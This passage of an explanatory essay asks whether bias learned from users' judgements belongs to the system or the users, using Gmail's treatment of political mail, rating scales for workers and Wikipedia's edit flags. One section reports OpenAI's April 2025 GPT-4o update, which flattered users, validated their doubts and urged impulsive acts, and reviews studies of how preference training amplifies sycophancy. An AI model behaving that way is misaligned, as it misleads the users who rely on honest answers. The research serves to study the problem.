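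Since the accounts were new, their owners' habits cannot explain the starting gap of 59.4 points. In the simple classifier described earlier, a new account has no personal weights, so only the pooled weights apply. The gap must have come from other people's flags, the senders' conduct, the content of the mail or Google's choices about how to weigh all of these. An owner could undo most of the gap, but only by repeatedly opening the spam folder and correcting the filter. Each of these tests used only four Gmail accounts, so the exact rates are less certain than those for the untouched accounts.

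### Google and the Republican committees blame different parties

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's Senate and House campaign committees filed their complaint in April 2022. They saw "only two conceivable explanations": Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors', or Google was deliberately helping Democrats. They thought the second more plausible. Google had already said publicly that Gmail adjusts to its users' preferences, but the RNC replied that the study had tested this explanation and that the gap had remained.

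The reply confuses two ways users affect a filter. The study tested how people's clicks change the treatment of their own mail, but it could not measure how millions of other people's clicks had already changed the pooled part of the filter. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the services may have learned from some voters' spam reports and applied the result to other voters, and write that they have no reason to think the companies set out to influence the election. One of the researchers, Muhammad Shahzad, later told the Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed", and complained that people were citing only some of the findings.

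The committees' comparison with Outlook and Yahoo is stronger evidence. All three services received mail from the same candidates. If bad mailing practices by Republicans were the whole explanation, the other two services would probably have penalised Republicans as well, but they did the opposite. Something particular to Gmail probably contributed. It could have been a political preference at Google, but it could also have been how Gmail's users flagged mail or how much weight Google gives to a signal such as volume.

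Google denied that political affiliation plays any part. It said that the same rules apply to all bulk senders, including YouTube, which it owns, and that users' actions are among the most important signals. It also pointed to factors that senders control, such as how often they send email and whether they buy their address lists.

Google gave two examples of how users affect the filter: moving a message to spam and adding a sender to one's contacts. Each concerned only the user's own account, so neither could have affected the untouched accounts. If users caused the gap, they must have been users of other accounts, and Google gave no figures for how often users had flagged each party's mail.

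### Spam traps and the dispute of 2025

Anti-spam specialists mostly blame the senders. Their evidence comes from a later round of the dispute, over WinRed, an online donation platform for Republican campaigns. In August 2025 the New York Post reported that Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, had complained that Gmail was treating emails with WinRed links as suspicious while letting through those with links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent.

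Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers computer crime, asked people who run spam traps for their explanation. A spam trap is an email address that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so mail sent to it suggests that the sender bought a list or collected addresses from the internet without permission. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors large numbers of traps, found that WinRed's emails hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's, and recorded a nearly fourfold increase in WinRed hits in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who heads SURBL, a widely used list of suspicious domains, said his company's traps showed a similar pattern.

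Users' feelings about a party can affect a complaint rate but not this evidence, because no reader decides whether to flag the mail. It is good evidence that some Republican senders had poor mailing practices in 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2020, the year of the university study. The counts also need to be compared with the total mail each side sent, since a platform whose customers send twice as much could hit twice as many traps with equally good lists. Krebs on Security wrongly dismisses the 2022 study as debunked work by political consultants.

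Targeted Victory had meanwhile run an experiment close to the one the university researchers thought impractical. According to Townhall, a conservative outlet, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. The version with the WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the version with the ActBlue link reached the inbox. If the firm reported this correctly, the link caused the difference. The test doesn't show how the link got its bad reputation. Many campaigns use WinRed links, so a careful campaign's emails could have gone to spam because a careless campaign had emailed addresses it bought.

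Part of the responsibility seems to lie with SURBL, although Google chose to use its blocklist. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* describes SURBL as a scapegoat for Google's political troubles. However, Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that Google stopped using the list in mid-September 2025 because the list had been flagging emails improperly. SURBL therefore had its own reputation to defend when it blamed the senders.

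On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to Google's chief executive about the Post's story. He warned that partisan treatment of "comparable messages" might be an unfair or deceptive practice, but made no finding that Google had broken the law. Whether the warning applies depends largely on which messages count as comparable. Two fundraising emails may read alike, but an operator has a reason to treat them differently if one of the senders often writes to people who never signed up.

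Barrabi also reports an estimate of the harm by Cameron Ellis (University of Iowa) and Lars Powell (University of Alabama), who calculated that WinRed lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, because of filtering in two periods of 2025. In the period that ended when Google dropped the blocklist, first-time donations from Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users combined fell 75 per cent below normal. In the other period, from February to April, those from Outlook users alone fell 83 per cent.

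The total works out to about $820 per missing donation. That is high for a first online gift, so the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers valued a new donor. The Outlook episode is also relevant to blame, because a political preference at Google could not have caused it.

### What the regulators and courts decided

The FEC dismissed the Republican complaint in January 2023 by a vote of 6–0, according to its case summary, *MUR #7991*. Under US election law, a corporation may not contribute to federal candidates, and a free service can count as a contribution if the company provides it to influence an election. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) concluded that Google ran its filter for commercial reasons, to make Gmail more useful and protect its brand. Even if the filter affected the parties differently, a benefit to one side would not by itself make the service a contribution.

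The analysis is less favourable to Google than the result. It notes that Google did not explain "with any specificity" why the study had found a disparity. It also notes that the study showed only a correlation between party and spam rates. The commission decided whether Google was legally liable, which depended on Google's purpose, but left open what had caused the disparity.

In August 2022 the FEC allowed Google to run a pilot in which Gmail's usual spam filter would not initially apply to mail from registered political committees that met certain security requirements. The pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Google said the RNC did not join. The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent RNC emails to users' spam folders for a short period each month from February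 to September.

Judge Daniel Calabretta of the federal district court in eastern California dismissed the case. In one ruling, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), he called the RNC's claims "pure speculation" that lacked facts from which he could infer hostility or bad faith. But he held that Google was not entitled to immunity under Section 230, which protects online services when they moderate content, according to techyes' *Judge dismisses republican national committee gmail spam case*.

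On 16 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), largely because the two parties had no relationship. The RNC had argued that Google was a common carrier, a business that carries people, goods or messages for the public and owes its customers certain duties. The judges replied that filtering is a service Google provides to Gmail users, and that the RNC neither used Gmail nor claimed that it had wanted to. For the same reason, the RNC could not sue under California's civil rights law, which protects people who deal with a business or intend to.

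The RNC also claimed that Google had negligently damaged its fundraising. The judges accepted that Google could arguably have foreseen some harm, but found that this did not create a duty of care. The RNC had shown little evidence of how much money it lost or how much of the loss the filter caused, and the judges feared that such a duty would discourage useful spam filtering. They also refused an injunction because, by the RNC's own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022.

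The judges did not decide whether the filter was biased. Their reasoning would cause trouble for many other senders. The clinic whose reminder went to spam, for example, could face the same objection if it did not use Gmail itself, however good its evidence that the filter had made a mistake. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even if the filters are responding correctly to senders' behaviour, a few companies have great power over political communication and do not have to answer for it.

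### Google's new programme for political senders

Google announced a new version of its programme in August 2026 and started it on 8 September, two months before the midterm elections. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, reports that participants must register with the FEC or a state or local election authority and pass identity and background checks. They must also keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.3 per cent over a 14-day period. Participants must also authenticate their mail with SPF and DKIM, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026).

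Accounts differ on what the campaigns get in return. Greenwood and The Philadelphia Inquirer describe the programme as a way past the spam filter. *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), written for the political technology company NGP VAN, says that the programme neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. According to Cocito, verification gives Gmail clearer information about a sender, which may improve delivery over time.

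Some Republicans welcomed the change as a remedy for bias, while the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called it a "VIP lane" for campaigns that would flood users with unwanted mail. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, suggested that it might show whether Republican emails were going to spam because of their politics or because of poor mailing practices. It could help because participants have to meet the same technical standards. If Gmail still sent more Republican mail to spam among participants with similar lists and sending habits, poor mailing practices would be a less convincing explanation.

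However, the 0.3 per cent limit relies on users' flags, so it could catch one party's campaigns more often for the same reason that the garden centre's mail went to spam and the bookshop's did not.

### Data that would separate the explanations

More counts of messages in spam folders would not settle who was responsible. Townhall reports that a group called Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 emails in March 2026 and alleged serious bias against Republican fundraising mail. Even if its figures are right, users' flags, senders' practices and Google's choices could each produce them. Different data would test each explanation:

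| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' flags | Complaint rates for each sender, and a rerun of the filter without the pooled flags | The gap shrinks sharply in the rerun |
| Senders' practices | Sending volume, sources of addresses, and spam-trap hits per million messages | The gap disappears between senders with similar practices |
| Google's choices | The filter's signals and weights, records of changes to them, and test emails that differ only in party | A gap remains between senders with similar practices and complaint rates |

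The explanations overlap, because people are more likely to flag mail they never asked for. If a campaign buys a list, its complaint rate may rise, and rerunning the filter without the flags would then make users seem responsible for the effects of the campaign's conduct. Avoiding this mistake would require comparing complaint rates for campaigns that write equally often and only to people who signed up. If one party's mail still drew more flags, its opponents might be flagging it for political reasons, or its messages might be more annoying. Comparing flags from supporters of different parties would help distinguish these two causes, but it would require sensitive information about readers' politics.

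If a gap remained after all these comparisons, it would count against Google's choices, but it would not prove that anyone at Google meant to help a party. An engineer could give too much weight to a signal that happened to be more common in Republican mail. Proving intent would require records of what Google's staff knew and why they made their decisions.

Google has the spam flags and the filter's weights, campaigns know where they got their addresses, and the companies that run spam traps have records of which emails hit them. Nobody outside these organisations has all the data. The FEC found too little reason to open an investigation, and the courts considered only the RNC's allegations when they dismissed its lawsuit, without weighing evidence. Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) reports that from 30 September 2025 Google would no longer show senders its reputation ratings for their domains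 and IP addresses.

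## How design lets users' biases through or holds them back

Nobody outside Google can rerun Gmail's filter without users' flags to see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. Researchers have come closer to that test with other systems, where an operator or experimenter changed how the system collected, weighed or displayed people's judgements. If the people stay much the same and the bias in the results changes, the design is part of the cause. The evidence comes from studies of customers who rate workers, people who rate chatbots' answers, and volunteers who undo bad edits on Wikipedia.

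### Star ratings of workers

Uber asks passengers to rate drivers from one to five stars. In *Discriminating Tastes*, Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) explained how a passenger's prejudice could contribute to a driver's dismissal. At the time, Uber usually averaged a driver's last 500 ratings and compared the result with a local target of about 4.6. Drivers who fell below the target risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or permanent removal. Drivers also had to keep a high rating to receive some guaranteed hourly rates.

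With such a high target, small differences matter. Suppose two drivers give equally good service and would both average 4.62 over 500 passengers. If 25 passengers give one of them four stars instead of five because of the driver's race, that driver's average falls to 4.57 and the driver could lose the job. Those passengers might not realise they had done harm, since many people think four stars is a good mark. Uber would not need to know anybody's race. The law forbids a company to dismiss workers for their race, but the company can act on ratings from customers who took race into account.

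Rosenblat and colleagues had no access to Uber's ratings, so they relied on studies of other markets. One found that Airbnb hosts were about 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with African-American names. They wrote that whether Uber's passengers rate drivers in a biased way was "an open empirical question" that outsiders could hardly answer. But they found that Uber could discount ratings it considered unfair. Drivers tended to get lower ratings when Uber raised its prices at busy times, and in some markets the company told them it would ignore ratings from trips with very high prices.

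In a 2025 Nature paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues analyzed the kind of data that Rosenblat and colleagues had lacked. The data came from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that used customers' ratings to calculate workers' pay. It covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to *Thumbs Up*, a summary from Rice Business, Jun's business school. White workers averaged 4.79 out of five stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

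The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The researchers found no racial disparity in ratings or income after the change. White workers received a thumbs up 95.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 95.4 per cent.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests that a five-star scale leaves room for subtle bias. A satisfied customer can give a non-white worker four stars and still feel generous, but because about 85 per cent of ratings were five stars, a four lowered the worker's average. On the new scale, the same customer has to decide whether the work was good or bad, and will probably choose "good". The customer's prejudice then no longer affects the pay calculation, though it may be as strong as before.

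The researchers also ran online experiments, in which participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. The thumbs scale weakened this link. Telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also weakened it, even though they still had five stars. The wording of the question therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of options.

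The field data cover one platform and only male workers. Because the switch was a surprise, customers are unlikely to have changed their behaviour in advance, but other changes at the same time could still have affected the result. Rice Business also says in its list of key findings that the disparity disappeared "for new workers", perhaps because established workers still had their old star ratings.

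A thumbs scale can still transmit prejudice strong enough to turn "good" into "bad". In the figures above, 4.6 per cent of non-white workers' ratings were negative, compared with 4.1 per cent of white workers' ratings. The difference may be due to chance, but it would matter more on a platform that dismissed workers for a few negative ratings than on one that paid them by their average rating. A simpler scale would not help the garden centre either, because the spam button already offers only one choice.

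### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users also give thumbs up and thumbs down, and researchers usually worry that these ratings are biased towards agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or endorses their beliefs when it should correct them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company admitted that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

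OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback became part of training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

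OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows why they matter. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter the user. Both signals run from 0 to 1.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

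Users like the flattering answer equally well in both cases, but training favours honesty at the lower weight and flattery at the higher one.

Review before release could still have stopped the update. It did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and gave this result more weight than the testers' doubts. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The model had been partly trained to please users, and the trial tested whether it did, so a bias in the training signal was likely to affect the trial as well.

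OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

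This is OpenAI's own early explanation, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". To measure the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without it.

### Raters' preferences in language models

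Developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when this training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs.

In a simple case, every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correcting answer another. Their result then becomes:

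new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing with a false belief minus the reward for correcting it, and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, a standard reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model originally agreed 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Training raises that rate to 27 per cent with β at 1 and to about 65 per cent with β at 5, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

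When answers vary, the reward gap depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer one answer. If raters favoured agreement 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten but rejected it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average gap would slightly favour correction. A developer who counted only how often agreement won would wrongly expect the gap to favour agreement.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers sampled more answers to those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often. The same procedure reduced agreement on the other questions,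 so stronger optimisation can also reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple case, a penalty equal to the reward gap would keep agreement at 20 per cent. The developer would need software that reliably recognises such agreement, and the researchers did not test their version of the penalty in training. They also suspect, but have not tested, that bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people may reward their own misconceptions. ChatGPT users judge answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

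In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ratings from the same people but varied the rating scale and the way they combined the ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, then used the ratings to train seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Men rated the same answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

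The researchers' own choices had larger effects. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while replacing the ratings with each answer's majority verdict lowered it by only 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Using only answers on which all raters agreed lowered the score by just 0.039, but this discarded the roughly 85 per cent of answers on which raters disagreed. The amount of data cannot explain all of these differences, however, because averaging the ratings left one value per answer, as the majority verdict did, yet lowered the score by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

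Five-point ratings also worked better than two-point ratings, lowering toxicity by 0.242 compared with 0.198. This seems to contradict the study of home-services workers because the two studies measured different things. Botelho and colleagues wanted customers to stop expressing small differences that reflected race, while Ali and colleagues wanted the model to learn from small differences in how toxic people found an answer. Ali and colleagues' two-point version also dropped all the neutral ratings, so the model had less to learn from. An operator choosing a scale needs to know whether the fine distinctions in its users' ratings are mostly prejudice or mostly information. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the toxicity in Ali and colleagues' study, and a lower score does not mean that a model treats groups more equally.

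How a developer collects preferences may matter too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used the same grading software to compare three collections of human judgements. For each collection, they calculated the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged answers as if they had asked the questions, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to study differences in values. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

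These collections differ in their raters, questions and answers as well as their instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of design from those of people. An experiment in the same study separates them better by giving 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. Placing the profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The users were synthetic, but the experiment shows that an operator can increase sycophancy after training, without collecting new ratings.

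Raters can also get too much of the blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models were trained on example answers selected by developers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. By the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

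Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than people's preferences. However, many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had learned from preferences, so some of the raters' influence could have entered that way. The finding is also weak evidence about GPT-4o, because the three models studied were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o's developer had added a new signal from its users.

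### Machine flags and human reviewers on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, volunteers review each other's edits and can revert (undo) those they think are damaging. They often pay closer attention to people who edit without an account, who are more likely to vandalise pages. This can be unfair to careful editors without accounts, and it lets bad edits by registered editors escape notice. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied whether software warnings change this habit.

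The software, called ORES, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Edits that score above a threshold get a coloured mark in the list that volunteers review, with a label ranging from "maybe damaging" to "very likely damaging". The list still shows whether the editor has an account and a user page, which is Wikipedia's version of a profile. A person, not the software, decides whether to revert the edit.

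TeBlunthuis and colleagues used data from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 to compare edits that scored just above a threshold with edits that scored just below it. These edits should be nearly alike except that only some carry the mark, so the mark probably causes any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold. The table gives the estimated chance of a revert on each side of the threshold.

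| Label and editors | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maybe damaging: no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging: account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging: no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging: account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging: account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging: account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap in revert rates between editors with and without accounts fell from 18 percentage points to 5.7. With the mark, volunteers reverted edits from both groups more often. The gap narrowed because the increase was larger for registered editors, whose edits volunteers had tended to overlook.

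This happened even though ORES was biased against editors without accounts. The volunteers who labelled edits to train it could not see on the labelling page who had made them, but the finished software still overestimated the damage from people without accounts. A biased model can therefore reduce a disparity if the people using it would otherwise rely on a cruder clue, an effect that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

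The mark had the opposite effect on registered editors without a user page. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the gap between them and editors with a user page grew from 1.6 points to 10.7. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been unfairly suspicious of these editors to begin with, or that the mark may have reinforced suspicion caused by the missing page. They could not tell which because they did not run an experiment that varied what volunteers saw about the editor.

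More reverts are not necessarily fairer. As a rough test of whether reverts were justified, the researchers counted how often a third editor restored the reverted edit. For editors without accounts, this fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08 per cent of reverts to 2.81 per cent. They found no clearly different effect for registered editors, but their estimates were too uncertain to show whether the many extra reverts of those editors' edits were equally justified.

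The results apply to edits near the thresholds, on a site where any volunteer can see a decision and reverse it. Most email users never check their spam folder, so few people would see a warning label there. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could not measure whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after it introduced the marks, because revert rates varied too much over time. They question whether software should use thresholds at all, since a threshold can cause two almost identical edits to receive very different treatment. Huggle, another tool for Wikipedia's volunteers, instead sorts edits so that people first review those most likely to be damaging.

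## Whether users' biases belong to the model

A platform can keep customers' prejudice out of workers' pay by replacing star ratings with a thumbs up or down, but that does not settle whose bias it was while the platform used stars. Operators tend to say that the software is neutral and the users are biased, while critics say that the software is biased. Both can be right, because "the model is biased" can be a claim about results, causes, blame or duties.

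### Four questions in one phrase

Deciding whether the output is biased takes a standard as well as a measurement. In the earlier example, the operator filtered the garden centre's mail and delivered the bookshop's, although the same share of each was unwanted. This disparity is a bias if the filter is meant to sort mail by whether people want it, but not if it is meant to sort mail by how many people complain. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle which standard to use, because fairness depends on the setting and people continue to dispute what it means.

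The bias had at least two causes. The garden centre's customers were quicker to flag mail, and the operator treated flags as a measure of how unwelcome the mail was.

The 300 customers did nothing wrong by flagging honestly. The operator may be at fault if it knew or should have known that customers of some companies flag more readily than customers of others.

Only the operator can change the rule, so the duty to correct it could fall on the operator, even a blameless one. Cooper and colleagues likewise accept that people may have to answer for a harm simply because they can explain it or hold a senior position.

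The bias also belongs to the model in a technical sense. If all 300 customers closed their accounts, the filter would still contain the garden centre's poor reputation and any weights trained on their flags. Engineers who wanted to remove the bias would have to look for it there, regardless of who was to blame.

### The mirror view

On one view, a model only reflects what its users do, so any bias in the output is theirs. Spam filtering supports this view well, because if spam is whatever the user does not want, the operator has no independent standard for correcting people. It applies one rule to every sender, and any difference in results comes from how people reacted. An accurate record of people's behaviour also has some value. If a list of popular searches revealed a common prejudice, a company that edited it out would be hiding something true about the public.

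The defence that a model only mirrors its users works better for a list than for a filter. A list describes what people did, whereas a filter acts on it because somebody at the company decided that it should. Pooling users' clicks also makes the mirror a poor comparison, because people see themselves in a mirror, while the patient who missed an appointment suffered the effects of other people's clicks.

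The operator also chooses which user behaviour to count. Google calculates its complaint rate from spam reports, but an operator that gave equal weight to replies and to messages users moved out of spam might rank the same senders quite differently. Both rankings would reflect the users, so the mirror view gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The ownership view

On a rival view, users are part of the system, and whoever chose to have the model learn from them is responsible for the result. This view draws support from what Selbst and colleagues call the "framing trap", the mistake of judging fairness without considering the whole system that produces the outcome.

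"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three ways of drawing a system's boundary. In the algorithmic frame, engineers ask only how well a model's outputs match the labels in its data. In the data frame, they also examine the inputs and labels, and may correct them. In the sociotechnical frame, they include the people and institutions whose decisions help produce the outcome.

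Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose it recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges reject 10 of those recommendations for one group and 2 for the other, they detain 10 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. Defendants would learn little from a guarantee that the software is fair, because the courts treat the groups differently even though the software treats them alike.

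The judges in this example act on the model's output, but a spam filter's users also supply its labels, which makes the problem worse. Engineers who tested the garden centre's filter against customers' flags would find it highly accurate, because those flags already contained the difference the engineers should have been looking for.

Selbst and colleagues discuss what to include when judging fairness, but not who is responsible for the result. Holding the operator responsible requires a further premise, that it chose these people as its source of evidence and could have chosen otherwise. This premise seems reasonable, since a restaurant that let diners vote on which waiter to dismiss would still be responsible for the dismissal.

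The view is wrong if owning the result means taking all the blame. The fans on Weibo who organised false reports against their idols' critics did wrong, and they are no less guilty because a company designed the report button. It also seems harsh to blame an operator for a pattern nobody could have expected, though it may still be reasonable to ask the operator to correct it.

### The shared view

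On a more flexible view, responsibility depends on how much control a party had, what it could foresee and how it benefited, so several parties can be responsible at once. Someone clearing out an inbox has almost no control over other people's mail and probably does not expect to affect it. A fan who joins a mass-reporting campaign also has little control, but knows what the campaign is for. The operator sets the rule, can study its effects and earns money from the service, so it usually has the largest share of the responsibility.

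These grounds do not all support the same kind of responsibility. Benefiting from a system is a poor reason to blame someone, since the patient benefited from the spam filter too. It is a better reason to impose costs, because it is fair for a company that profits from users' unpaid judgements to pay for checking them.

A company that never measures disparities can truthfully say that it knew of none, so a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward it for not looking. The shared view therefore has to consider what a party should have found out. It also has to name someone who must act, or the operator, the senders and the users may each wait for the others.

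### Changing the users or the design

One can test these views by changing only the users, and then only the design. In the first test, the garden centre would have customers who flag messages as rarely as the bookshop's do. In the second, the operator would divide each company's complaint rate by its customers' general readiness to flag, which it would estimate from how often they report messages that are certainly spam.

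| | Bookshop | Garden centre | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original case | 0.1% complaints | 0.3% complaints | Only the garden centre goes to spam |
| Same design, other users | 0.1% complaints | 0.1% complaints | Both reach the inbox |
| Same users, other design | 2% estimated unwanted | 2% estimated unwanted | Both get the same treatment |

Either change removes the bias, which therefore needed both the customers' habits and the operator's rule.

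The last row is a problem for the mirror view, because a bias that simply belonged to the users should have followed them from one design to the other. The actual change from stars to thumbs gave a similar result. The middle row is a problem for anyone who thinks the rule is biased in itself, because the same rule did no harm with other customers. That row does not refute the ownership view, though, since the operator also chose whose flags to use. The shared view fits both results, but the substitutions show only causes, not what anyone foresaw or gained.

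The second substitution also needs a limit. Any bias disappears under some design, and an operator could treat both companies alike by delivering every message, including the fraudulent ones. A fair comparison requires an alternative that does the job about as well. Selbst and colleagues describe a similar requirement in US discrimination law. Even if an employer shows that a test is job-related and necessary for the business, a worker harmed by it can still challenge it by pointing to an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use.

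In practice, changing the design also changes how users behave. For example, people flag fewer emails as spam when unsubscribing is easier. Comparing Gmail with Outlook is even harder, because the two services differ in both their users and their designs.

### Agency laundering

Companies can be open about relying on users' judgements, or they can use those judgements to avoid responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call the second practice "agency laundering". They introduce it with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears angering the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people who also want to abolish it, then tells the angry colleagues that the committee made the decision.

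By their definition, a party launders its agency when:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that another person, group or process helps to cause what happens there.
3. It presents the other's actions as having some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is morally responsible.

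The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who expected the same result but appointed the committee out of a real commitment to democratic government would have to explain only the decision to appoint it. The dishonest chair owes an explanation for abolishing the subject, which the committee lets the chair avoid giving.

Rubel and colleagues' clearest example also involves users. In 2017 ProPublica reporters found that advertisers on Facebook could target an antisemitic category of more than 2,200 people, which Facebook's software had created from what users wrote in their profiles. The software displayed a message that the audience was too small and suggested adding other categories. Facebook explained that algorithms had made the categories from users' answers, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated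 such a use.

Users who described themselves in that way were to blame for doing so. But Facebook had decided to turn profiles into categories for sale and to save money by not having people check them. According to Rubel and colleagues, Facebook's response directed attention to the algorithm and away from those decisions.

A company can also use its customers' collective behaviour as an excuse. Uber encouraged drivers to work at times when it predicted high demand and higher fares. If enough drivers came, supply met demand and the higher fares disappeared. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of these fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this laundering, because Uber designed the pricing and sent the messages that helped remove the higher fares. They do not object in the same way to Uber's reminders that a driver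 is close to an earnings goal, because the company admitted using them to keep people driving.

A mail company would launder its agency if it told the clinic only that users had decided the matter, but not if it explained that it pools users' flags and defended its complaint-rate limit. Google publishes its limits, which counts in its favour, though the FEC noted that Google had not specifically explained the gap between the parties.

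The definition cannot settle the dispute between the mirror and ownership views because it presupposes that the party is morally responsible, which a defender of the mirror view would deny. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook had authority over its platform and already restricted some content and advertising, so it could not plausibly call itself a mere conduit. They leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident. This matters for spam filters, whose operators may sincerely believe they are only following their users.

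### Whether correction overrules users

If the operator adjusts for how readily customers flag, each complaint from a garden centre customer will count a third as much as one from a bookshop customer. The garden centre's customers could fairly object that the company is replacing their judgement with its own.

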